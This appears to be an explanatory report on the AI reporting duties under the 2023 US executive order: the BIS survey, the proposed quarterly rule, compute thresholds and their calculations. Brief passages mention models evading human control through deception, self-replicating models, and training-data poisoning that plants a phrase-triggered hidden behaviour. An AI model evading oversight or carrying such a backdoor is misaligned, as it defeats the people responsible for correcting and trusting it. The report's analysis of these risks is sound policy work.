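# Reporting duties for powerful AI models under the 2023 US executive order

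## The order, the statute behind it and the first safety frameworks

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Most of its text dealt with the government's own work, such as studies and technical guidelines. In section 4.2, however, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to make the developers of the most powerful AI models report to the federal government on the models they were training, how they guarded them against theft, and what they found when they tested them for dangerous capabilities. He relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president direct and question industry for the national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that surveys defense industries, sent companies a mandatory questionnaire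 in January 2024. It proposed a rule on quarterly reporting that September but had not made it final when Trump revoked the order.

Around the same time, three leading developers published their own policies on much the same subjects. These policies, usually called safety frameworks, set out which dangerous capabilities a company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2024. The frameworks were voluntary, and the order gave the government no power to enforce them.

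### What section 4.2(a) required

In section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two sets of duties. One set fell on companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", potential dual-use foundation models. That is the order's name for a large general-purpose model that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious security risk. Helping non-experts to make biological weapons is one example in the definition, and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws is another. These companies had to give the government information "on an ongoing basis" about:

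- any current or planned work to train, develop or produce such a model, including the physical and digital protection of the training process;
- who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of the model's red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives, for instance to improve those results.

The other set applied to any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

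All of these are duties to report information to the government. Section 4.2(a) did not require companies to seek approval before training or releasing a model, and it set no test result at which they had to stop. Officials sometimes spoke as if it did more. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, who wanted the government to know that systems were safe before release and added that "companies need to meet that bar". The order set a threshold for reporting but no safety standard that models had to meet. Boak also noted that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard in their tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the government, still had to produce one.

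### Training, weights, red-teaming and compute

A large AI model is in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and training is the process of setting them. During training, a language model receives a stretch of text and guesses the next word. The training software compares the guess with the real word and adjusts each number slightly to bring the guess closer, then repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. BIS later proposed a broad definition of training that covered any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including the shorter rounds after the main run in which developers adjust a model to people's ratings of its answers.

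Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The order defines a weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's output in response to an input. Weights are stored in files, which are easy to copy. Someone with a copy and enough computers can run the model out of reach of the developer's filters and usage rules, and can train it further for purposes the developer would refuse. That is why the order treated the ownership and protection of weights as a separate subject.

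Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to learn where it fails. The order defines it as a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and usually carried out by dedicated teams that adopt an adversary's methods. For an AI model, biologists may spend days trying to extract help with a pathogen, or security specialists may check whether the model can find a way into a computer network. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but testers with limited time can miss weaknesses, and their results apply only to the version they tested. A statement that a model passed is therefore of little use without a description of the test.

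Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The order's provisional threshold for models was 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genetic code. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, along with conditions on how the machines connect. A cluster running at that maximum would take 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer. The total also depends on how operations are counted. The most common step in training multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and BIS later specified that this counts as two operations. Compute is a practical basis for a reporting duty because a developer can estimate it before training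 starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War, and three of its titles are still in use. Russell (2025) described them in *Defense Production Act*, testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Under Title I, agencies can make companies fill certain orders ahead of others and can control the distribution of scarce goods. They placed more than 2.5 million priority orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, nearly all for military goods and services. Under Title III, they can pay to maintain or expand production through purchases, loans and similar incentives. Title VII holds general provisions, including the power to survey industry for weaknesses, which the president delegated to the Commerce Department in 2012. Biden cited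 the Act as a whole in section 4.2(a), but BIS named section 705, in Title VII, when it published its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Section 705 lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, including for studies of how well American industry can support the national defense. The reporting duties thus relied on the power to collect information rather than the better-known powers to command production or prioritize orders, and lawyers disputed whether a power to study industry allowed the government to require ongoing reports on the safety tests of commercial AI models.

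### What an order, a survey and a proposed rule can bind

An executive order is a written instruction from the president that binds officials in the executive branch. It does not by itself create a duty for a private company. The wording of section 4.2(a) fits this, since it says that the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" the reports. Companies had no duty to report under the section until Commerce used a power that Congress had granted by statute. The next president can revoke an order with a signature, without a vote in Congress or a period of public comment.

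A mandatory survey is a questionnaire that recipients must answer because a statute lets the agency demand answers. BIS runs such surveys regularly, and most cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and research spending in an industry important to defense. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline, it sent its AI survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Only those companies had to answer. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS already had a number for its industrial surveys and planned to use it for the quarterly AI reports. BIS called the January questionnaire a "mandatory survey" in the Federal Register and a "pilot survey" in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting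 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Both descriptions can be accurate, since an agency can compel answers while treating the exercise as a trial for something permanent.

A proposed rule is a draft regulation and binds nobody. An agency publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, invites comments, and may then issue a final rule. A final rule has the force of law for everyone within its scope, whether or not the agency has written to them, and repealing one normally takes another round of notice and comment. BIS released its proposed rule on 9 September 2024, published it two days later and took comments until 11 October. In the explanatory part of the notice, BIS wrote that companies "would be required" to report each quarter. The draft regulation printed after it is worded as a command ("are required to submit a notification")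 because that text would have become law if BIS had adopted it. The press release also used the present tense, stating that the proposed rule "requires developers of the most powerful AI models" to report in detail. BIS never adopted the rule, so developers never had to report under it.

A safety framework has no such legal force. Anthropic (2023) said in announcing its policy that its board had approved the document and must approve any change after consulting the Long Term Benefit Trust. This check is internal to the company, so Anthropic could rewrite its promises at any time with the board's agreement.

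### The sequence of events

The companies' documents and the government's measures came out in alternation, which matters for any claim that one produced the other.

| Date | Event | Binding on |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House | Nobody in law |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic, by its own promise |
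| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Federal agencies |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework (Beta) | OpenAI, by its own promise |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS issues its mandatory survey | The companies that received it |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind, by its own promise |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes the proposed rule | Nobody unless made final |
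| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | Federal agencies |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the July commitments. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, and to share information about managing AI risks with governments and each other. These promises cover, in outline, two of the order's three subjects, testing and model weights. They don't cover the third, training, because they include nothing like a duty to tell the government about a model that a company is still training or only planning.

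In the same fact sheet, the administration announced that it was drafting an executive order. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) repeated this on 12 September and described the commitments as a bridge to government action. A week later, Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect, pledging to pause training whenever its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Biden signed the order about six weeks after that. The order therefore cannot have caused the earliest of the three frameworks, and any resemblance between the two must come from a common source or from the policy's influence on the order.

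Government may still have influenced Anthropic's policy. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that specialized in testing whether models could copy and sustain themselves without human help. It also named emerging policy proposals in the UK, the EU and the US, and noted that its rules for releasing current models overlapped substantially with the July commitments. The company knew by then that an order was coming, so it may also have acted in anticipation of it. But in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, Anthropic said it had published its policy because it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

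The order's influence on OpenAI's framework, which came out seven weeks later, is less clear. On 26 October 2023, four days before Biden signed, OpenAI (2023) described a Preparedness Framework in development in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit. In the published *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI presented it as one more way of meeting its July commitments. The order may have affected the final wording, but the project was already under way.

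Google DeepMind is the only one of the three that published its framework after BIS sent out its survey, so its framework is the one the order is most likely to have influenced. But Google had also signed the July commitments, and two of its main rivals had published frameworks by May 2024. The timing is equally consistent with all of these influences.

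## Which models and companies were covered

The order defined a dual-use foundation model by its capabilities, which developers can't measure until they have trained the model. Because the order also required reports on models that companies were only planning to train, section 4.2(b) added a test that a company can apply in advance, based on the amount of computation used in training. The two tests cover different models, and most disputes over who had to report come from that difference.

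### The definition in section 3(k)

The executive order sets five conditions for a dual-use foundation model. The model must be trained on broad data, which excludes a system trained only on X-rays. Its training must generally use self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw data without people labeling the right answers, for example by predicting the next word of a text. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, which is not an exact threshold but excludes small models however capable they are. It must be applicable across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

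A company can check a model's size or the source of its data in its own records. The condition about dangerous tasks is much harder to apply, because the order does not define a high level of performance, a serious risk or an easy modification. The wording on modification matters because developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, and someone who holds the weights can often undo the refusals with a little more training. A model that would help with a weapon after that training meets the condition even if it refuses now.

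Biden gave three examples of dangerous tasks:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets;
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

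The words "such as by" introduce the list as examples, so a model could also qualify through another danger of similar weight. The weapons example covers models that help beginners. A model that speeds up the work of trained weapons scientists but is no use to a beginner does not fit it, though it might still fit the general words about security. The example about human control does not specify whether the model or a person using it does the evading.

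Under the last part of the definition, a model qualifies even if users receive it with technical safeguards that attempt to block its unsafe capabilities. A developer could not avoid the reporting duties by, for example, adding a filter for questions about pathogens.

### The thresholds that stood in for the definition

Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define and regularly update the technical conditions that would make a model or a computing cluster subject to reporting. The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary defined the conditions, fixed computing thresholds applied. BIS proposed somewhat different conditions in the Federal Register in September 2024.

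| | Order, section 4.2(b) | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
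| Cluster network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster site | Machines together in a single datacenter | No condition |

The network condition separates a training cluster from a warehouse of loosely connected servers. Chips that train one model together must exchange results constantly, and slow links would leave them idle. The machines need only be "transitively" connected, meaning that a chain of fast links joins them. BIS's proposed rule would have raised the required speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower networks. It would also have removed the single-datacenter condition, so that clusters spread across several datacenters counted. For example, a company with two datacenters, each at 6 × 10^19 operations per second and joined by fast enough cables, had no cluster to report under the order's wording but would have had one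 of 1.2 × 10^20 under the proposed rule. With the words "without sparsity", BIS excluded the higher speeds that chip makers often advertise for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, noted that specialized biological tools generally take about a hundred times less computation to train than general-purpose models. They were unsure whether a compute threshold suits such tools, because researchers have not established a close link between computation and ability for them, data quality matters much more, and many groups could afford to cross the threshold. The order also did not define "primarily", and Encode, an advocacy group that supported the proposed rule, asked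 BIS to clarify which models count as trained primarily on biological data. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, researchers had estimated that one model met the biological threshold, while no developer had officially reported one that met the general threshold. The draft regulation contained only the general threshold, so it would not have covered models that met only the biological one.

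### Working out the numbers

A cluster at the reporting threshold would take 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations if it ran at its theoretical maximum. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 35% of that maximum, the run would take 10^6 / 0.35 ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days. A cluster half as fast would take about 66 days at the same rate of use. Its owner would not have to report the cluster, but would have to report a model trained on it with more than 10^26 operations. The cluster duty thus applied to organizations that could cross the model threshold within about a month.

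The number of chips needed to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second depends on the type of chip and the precision of the numbers it processes. Heim and Koessler give the speed of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a cluster would need 10^20 / (3.12 × 10^14), or about 320,000 A100s. Chips often run about twice as fast each time the length of the numbers is halved. If that pattern holds, the threshold would take about 640,000 A100s for 32-bit numbers and about 160,000 for 8-bit numbers. Neither the order nor the proposed rule specifies a precision. Both refer to a theoretical maximum, which suggests using the precision at which a chip is fastest. Both also count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so an operation on an 8-bit integer adds as much to the total as one on a 32-bit floating-point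 number.

Whether a company must report can also depend on BIS's rule that a multiply-accumulate step, D = A × B + C, counts as two operations. BIS called this "consistent with industry conventions", but chips often perform the step as a single instruction, so an engineer could reasonably count one. Under BIS's rule, a run of 6 × 10^25 such steps comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations and exceeds the reporting threshold, but counting each step once would put it well below. The order itself defined a floating-point operation more loosely, as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving such numbers, so someone who read it literally might count storing the result in D as a third operation.

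CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, asked BIS for consistent guidance on measuring compute and pointed to principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Heim and Koessler recommended the same guidance because no standard method existed, but said the exact details are not critical as long as the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year. That is fair for the general trend, but a factor of two in measured compute determines whether a company near the reporting threshold must report.

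### Hard cases at the boundary

Suppose a company trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, and the model can only generate video and has no dangerous ability. The model does not meet the definition in section 3(k). But on a literal reading the company still had to report, because section 4.2(b) applied the duties to "any model" above the threshold, and the draft regulation covered "any AI model training run" above it. Neither text exempted companies that could show their model was harmless. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but lets the provider rebut this. Companies had less need for an exemption under the US rules, which only required them to report.

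A dangerous model below the compute threshold is the more serious case. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and could guide a beginner through making a pathogen would meet the definition in section 3(k), yet the interim thresholds did not oblige Commerce to demand reports on it. The proposed rule would have covered such a model only if its developer also had a training run over 10^26 operations. After notifying BIS of that run, the company would have received questions about its dual-use foundation models generally, including smaller ones, because BIS defined those models by ability, without a compute figure.

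Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, concluded that the order left it unclear whether fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model, counts toward the threshold. BIS's definition of training expressly includes fine-tuning, but its proposed rule applied the threshold to a training run, whereas the order applied it to a model. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, exceeds the order's threshold if every stage counts. Whether the model exceeds the proposed rule's threshold depends on whether the two stages are one run, and BIS's definition of a run as "any process" by which a model learns does not settle that. CCIA complained that the definition was unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that companies would not have to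 report.

Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the count. By their figures, it usually takes about 1% of the computation of the main training run, and the most they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Downstream developers also fine-tune models so often that measuring each version would be a heavy burden. But the figures describe models up to 2024, and a small amount of computation can have a large effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other changes after the main run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model that used 2 × 10^25 operations might then perform like an unimproved one that used 10^26 or more. They think regulators should allow for this when they choose the threshold, rather than try to measure it model by model.

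In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability even if its own training stays well below the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos found the order unclear on whether such reuse of a model counts toward the threshold. If an American company had trained the larger model with more than 10^26 operations, it would still have had to report that model. The EU's AI Act is more explicit. One of its recitals says that the total should include activities meant to enhance a model before its release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

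BIS placed the duty on any "covered U.S. person", which includes entities organized under US law and their foreign branches. A US company therefore could not avoid the duty by training a model at a branch abroad. The definition does not mention subsidiaries incorporated in other countries, which are separate legal entities. If such a subsidiary trained a model, the US parent's duty would probably have depended on whether the parent itself was conducting or planning the training run.

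The proposed rule also covered universities. The order required "companies" to report models, and BIS read the word to mean any organized group of persons, such as academic institutions and research centers. Few universities could have reached the model threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming an optimistic price for rented chips and excluding staff and earlier experiments. For clusters, the order itself already covered individuals and "other organizations or entities" as well as companies.

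The draft regulation did not apply to foreign laboratories that trained their models abroad, so the reports would not have covered the largest Chinese models. In section 4.2(c) of the order, Biden directed Commerce to propose separate rules for foreign laboratories that rented computers from American cloud companies. The cloud company would have to report the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The interim test required both more than 10^26 operations and a cluster capable of 10^20 per second. Biden based this part of the order on emergency economic powers, not the DPA. The definition of a covered person in BIS's draft included every US citizen, wherever they lived, and so included American researchers at foreign laboratories. The draft did not say when an employee's work on a run would count as conducting it.

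### How many companies and models were over the line

When BIS published the proposal, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The estimate counts companies that exceeded either the model or the cluster threshold, so it could consist entirely of firms that owned large clusters and had never trained a model above 10^26 operations. BIS also said that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so in September 2024 the duty applied almost entirely to models that companies were planning or still training. Heim and Koessler treat this as a deliberate choice to target models beyond the current frontier, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 also covers models at the frontier. The US threshold placed a lighter burden on industry, but its compute test excluded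 virtually all models in public use, including those that developers were already testing for dangerous capabilities.

For its remark, BIS cited a study of April 2024 by Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how much computation goes into AI models. Epoch counted more than 40 models trained with over 10^23 operations and released in 2023, against two in 2020, and calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 during 2024 if growth continued at its usual rate. A later list from Epoch AI, from mid-2025, names 33 models above 10^25. The estimates for some of them show where the line fell:

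| Model | Estimated training operations | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |

GPT-4 used about a fifth of the threshold of 10^26 operations, and Grok-3 used about 22 times as much as GPT-4. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above the threshold, and Claude Opus 4 may have stayed below it, since Epoch gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Eight of the 33 models have no figure. Where developers publish too little, Epoch often infers computation from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known totals, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An underestimate of that size would put GPT-4.5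 above the threshold. Two is therefore a reasonable estimate of the number of models above the threshold in mid-2025, with several uncertain models just below it.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 operations would grow from 10 by 2026 to about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, the projections range from about 10 models in the conservative scenario to about 80 in the aggressive one. These totals exclude unannounced models and count a model and its fine-tuned versions as one.

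If Epoch's estimate of Grok-3's training compute is roughly right, xAI very probably crossed the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations before Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no run above the threshold when they consulted Epoch's list on 30 December 2024. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, is the first model above it in Epoch's data, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. If xAI had not yet reached 10^26 on 20 January, it would have had to perform at least 3.6 × 10^26 operations in the 39 days before the end of February, with no time left for testing. That requires an average of about 1.1 × 10^20 operations per second, or a cluster with a theoretical maximum of about 3 × 10^20 at 35% use. It is unclear whether BIS knew, because it treats companies' answers as confidential.

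### The dispute over compute as a trigger

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that commented on the proposed rule, told BIS that computing power is a poor measure of risk. It argued that some models trained with a great deal of computing power may pose little threat, while better-performing models trained with less could be far more dangerous. It wanted BIS to set thresholds based on performance and adjust them as capabilities changed. It also noted that draft guidelines issued in July 2024 by the US AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, had recommended judging risk by capabilities.

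Later work has strengthened this criticism. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a higher level of ability over time. Among the largest models, more computation has not always produced a visible lead. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. The comparison is good evidence that computation is a poor way to rank the leading models, but much weaker evidence on whether it can separate them from the thousands of far smaller ones.

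*Beyond Training* (2026) points out another gap, which is that the order's threshold and the EU's both ignore the computation a model uses when it answers. A model can improve its results by reasoning at length or by producing many answers and choosing among them, and developers now rely heavily on these methods. The paper suggests, without having measured it, that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses such methods. The order's requirement to report computing clusters partly covered the gap, since machines that can train a model can also run it, but a report on a cluster would not reveal what a particular model could do.

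Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism. They say that computation correlates with how well a model predicts its training data, prediction with ability, and ability with risk. Because each link is imperfect, they call computation a "very crude proxy" for risk and defend it only as an initial filter for deciding which developers a regulator should question. The figure is available before training and is hard to manipulate. A company can stay under a performance threshold by aiming for a lower benchmark score without making its model much less capable, but cutting computation with the same methods does reduce ability. Because the measure is crude, they would attach only light duties to it, mainly reporting and evaluation, and use tests of the model to decide which protections it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that thresholds for compute, capability and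 risk have different functions and cannot replace one another.

The Center's proposed performance threshold could have worked for finished models but not for training plans, because a model that a company is only planning has no performance score. Commerce could have kept the 10^26 threshold for plans and added a second trigger for any model that scored above a set level on tests of dangerous ability. Heim and Koessler themselves suggest combining training compute with capability evaluations, so that regulators catch the most capable models. The second trigger would have covered the pathogen model at 5 × 10^25, provided that its developer ran the tests and reported the results honestly.

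A compute threshold also depends on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the order nor the EU's Act had set up an independent technical way to check that reported figures were accurate or that companies had disclosed every relevant run. Heim and Koessler list outside verification among the advantages of compute, because cloud providers can see how much a customer uses without seeing its data or model. But governments would still have to arrange such checks, and a company that owns its machines has no cloud provider to confirm its figures.

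The Secretary could also change the threshold, and Encode asked BIS to preserve this flexibility. There are good reasons to move it in either direction. Efficient new methods let developers reach dangerous abilities with less computation, which argues for lowering it. Falling prices let more and smaller developers exceed a fixed threshold, which argues for raising it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. A large cut would also have changed the character of the scheme by covering many more models. Epoch counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations by May 2025. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computation needed for harmful campaigns with that needed for ordinary business and academic work, and found that the computation in a single academic experiment could generate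 hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. Any threshold low enough to stop such a campaign would also cover ordinary research, so that kind of harm needs a different sort of rule.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what policymakers care about and what they can measure. It notes that SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, set its threshold by training cost, at $100 million. The order's drafters chose a computing threshold above what existing models had used and relied on the Secretary to revise it as the technology advanced. In September 2024, BIS proposed keeping the threshold for models at 10^26 operations, and Trump revoked the order before any revision took effect.

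## Reporting training runs: the 2024 survey and the proposed quarterly rule

The order's first reporting duty covered ongoing and planned training, along with the physical and digital protection of the training process. Reports on planned training give officials time to ask questions before a model exists, but they depend on the company's own account of its intentions, and a company may discuss a model for years before committing money to it.

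### When an intention became reportable

Section 4.2(a) applied to companies "developing, or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, but the order did not define "demonstrating an intent to develop". The word "demonstrating" suggests outward steps, such as signing a contract for enough computing power, approving a budget or announcing a model, even one due in two years. On that reading, a chief executive's private ambition would not count.

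BIS replaced the phrase with a time limit in its draft regulation in the Federal Register. A company would have had to report if it "plans, within six months, to engage in" a training run above the compute threshold. Under this wording, a decision to train counts whether it is secret or public, and a press release about a model due in two years triggers nothing until the start date is six months away. BIS did not say how firm a plan has to be. The draft defines "knowledge" by reference to BIS's export-control regulations, where the term includes awareness that something will very probably happen, but the word appears nowhere else in the draft. The draft therefore gave no test for a company whose managers thought a run likely but had not yet approved it, or for one that budgeted 9 × 10^25 operations and meant to extend the run past 10^26 if early results were good.

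The duty's protection requirement covered the "integrity" of the training process, meaning its freedom from tampering, against "sophisticated threats". An intruder or disloyal employee could, for example, alter the training data to plant a hidden behavior that ordinary tests miss and that a particular phrase later triggers. BIS explained that hostile actors might disable or manipulate models, and that the government could not rely on a model in defense products without knowing how its developer had guarded it. Neither the order nor the draft defined a sophisticated threat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, suggested that companies describe their defenses using security levels published by RAND, a research organization, which would have let BIS compare companies' answers. MIRI also wanted BIS to ask who could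 touch the hardware, how operators logged activity on it, and how companies vetted new and departing staff.

### The January 2024 survey

BIS issued its questionnaire on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke about it at Stanford University the same day. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, which reproduces a Wired report, quotes her as describing a survey that would require companies to tell Commerce "every time they train" a new large language model and to hand over the safety data. A single questionnaire covers only what a company is doing and planning when it answers, so notice of each later run would need either repeated questionnaires or a standing rule.

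Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that developers "now must share" vital information with Commerce, but did not mention a survey. BIS gave the survey's date and described its recipients in its September notice. The law firm Mayer Brown inferred from that notice, in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), that the January announcement had referred to the survey.

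BIS described the recipients as companies "identified as developing or planning to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. It never named them, said how many there were or explained how it had identified them. The Wired report mentions OpenAI, Google and Amazon as companies that the requirement would affect, but this does not establish that they received the survey. BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies does not establish the number of recipients either, since it refers to companies over the thresholds in September. If the description is exact, a company that owned a very large cluster but was neither developing nor planning to develop such a model would not have received the survey, although the order required it to report the cluster.

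As for the questions, BIS wrote that the survey collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)". A more detailed picture comes from SIIA (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group of nearly 400 companies that wrote to BIS about the proposed rule and asked for changes to the survey. Its complaints point to at least these subjects:

- scores on benchmarks of general performance, which SIIA called imperfect proxies that companies could game;
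- evaluations for dangerous capabilities, where SIIA wanted BIS to specify the unwanted behaviors more precisely;
- the role of outside evaluators, who in SIIA's view are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release;
- whether a company would "pause" development or deployment.

SIIA also asked for more open-ended answers, so some questions probably offered a fixed set of choices. This account is reconstructed from one critic's letter, and SIIA did not always separate the questions BIS had already asked from those it feared BIS would ask next.

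Officials first described the answers in October 2024. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that the companies had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. The department's own *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) repeats this sentence almost word for word, so it adds no independent confirmation. Neither statement mentions the protection of model weights. Officials also did not disclose how many companies had answered, which models they had described, what the tests had found, or whether anyone in government had acted on the results.

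The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been more open about other industries. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the microelectronics survey says that BIS had produced an initial report and expected to release further findings in aggregate form. BIS published nothing comparable about the AI survey. Aggregation would have protected AI developers less well, because so few companies were working at this scale that even a total, such as the number planning runs above a certain size, could have pointed to particular firms.

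### The proposed reporting cycle

The proposed rule would have replaced BIS's one-time questionnaire with a quarterly cycle that began with a notice. Any covered company that was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the cluster threshold, or planned to do either within six months, would have had to email BIS by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each notice had to identify activities planned for the following six months, so the April notice would have covered plans up to 15 October. A company that had answered the January survey in full would have reported only what had changed.

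The law firm Steptoe (2024), which analyzed the proposal for clients, read the draft as allowing the notice to be fairly general. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to provide the details. If BIS found an answer incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct it, and another 14 each time a correction still fell short. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company had seven days and, in this case, could request more time. BIS set no deadlines for itself.

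A company that stopped doing reportable work would still have had to affirm to BIS every quarter that it had nothing to report. After seven consecutive affirmations, the duty would have lapsed until the company had something to report again. Mayer Brown noted that a company that failed to comply risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial next to the cost of a large training run, so the threat of prison would have been the main deterrent.

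### One company's year

Suppose BIS had adopted the rule unchanged, and a developer decides in February to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, starting on 1 June. Its cluster is just below the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second and runs at 35% of its theoretical maximum, so training takes 2 × 10^26 / (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 5.7 million seconds, or 66 days. Suppose also that BIS sends its questions a week after each notice.

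| Date | Event | Duty under the draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Managers approve the run | None until the next notice date |
| 15 April | First notice | List the run and anything else planned to 15 October |
| 22 April | BIS sends questions | Answer by 22 May |
| 29 May | BIS finds the answers incomplete | Correct them by 12 June |
| 1 June | Training starts | None |
| 19 June | BIS asks for a clarification | Reply by 26 June |
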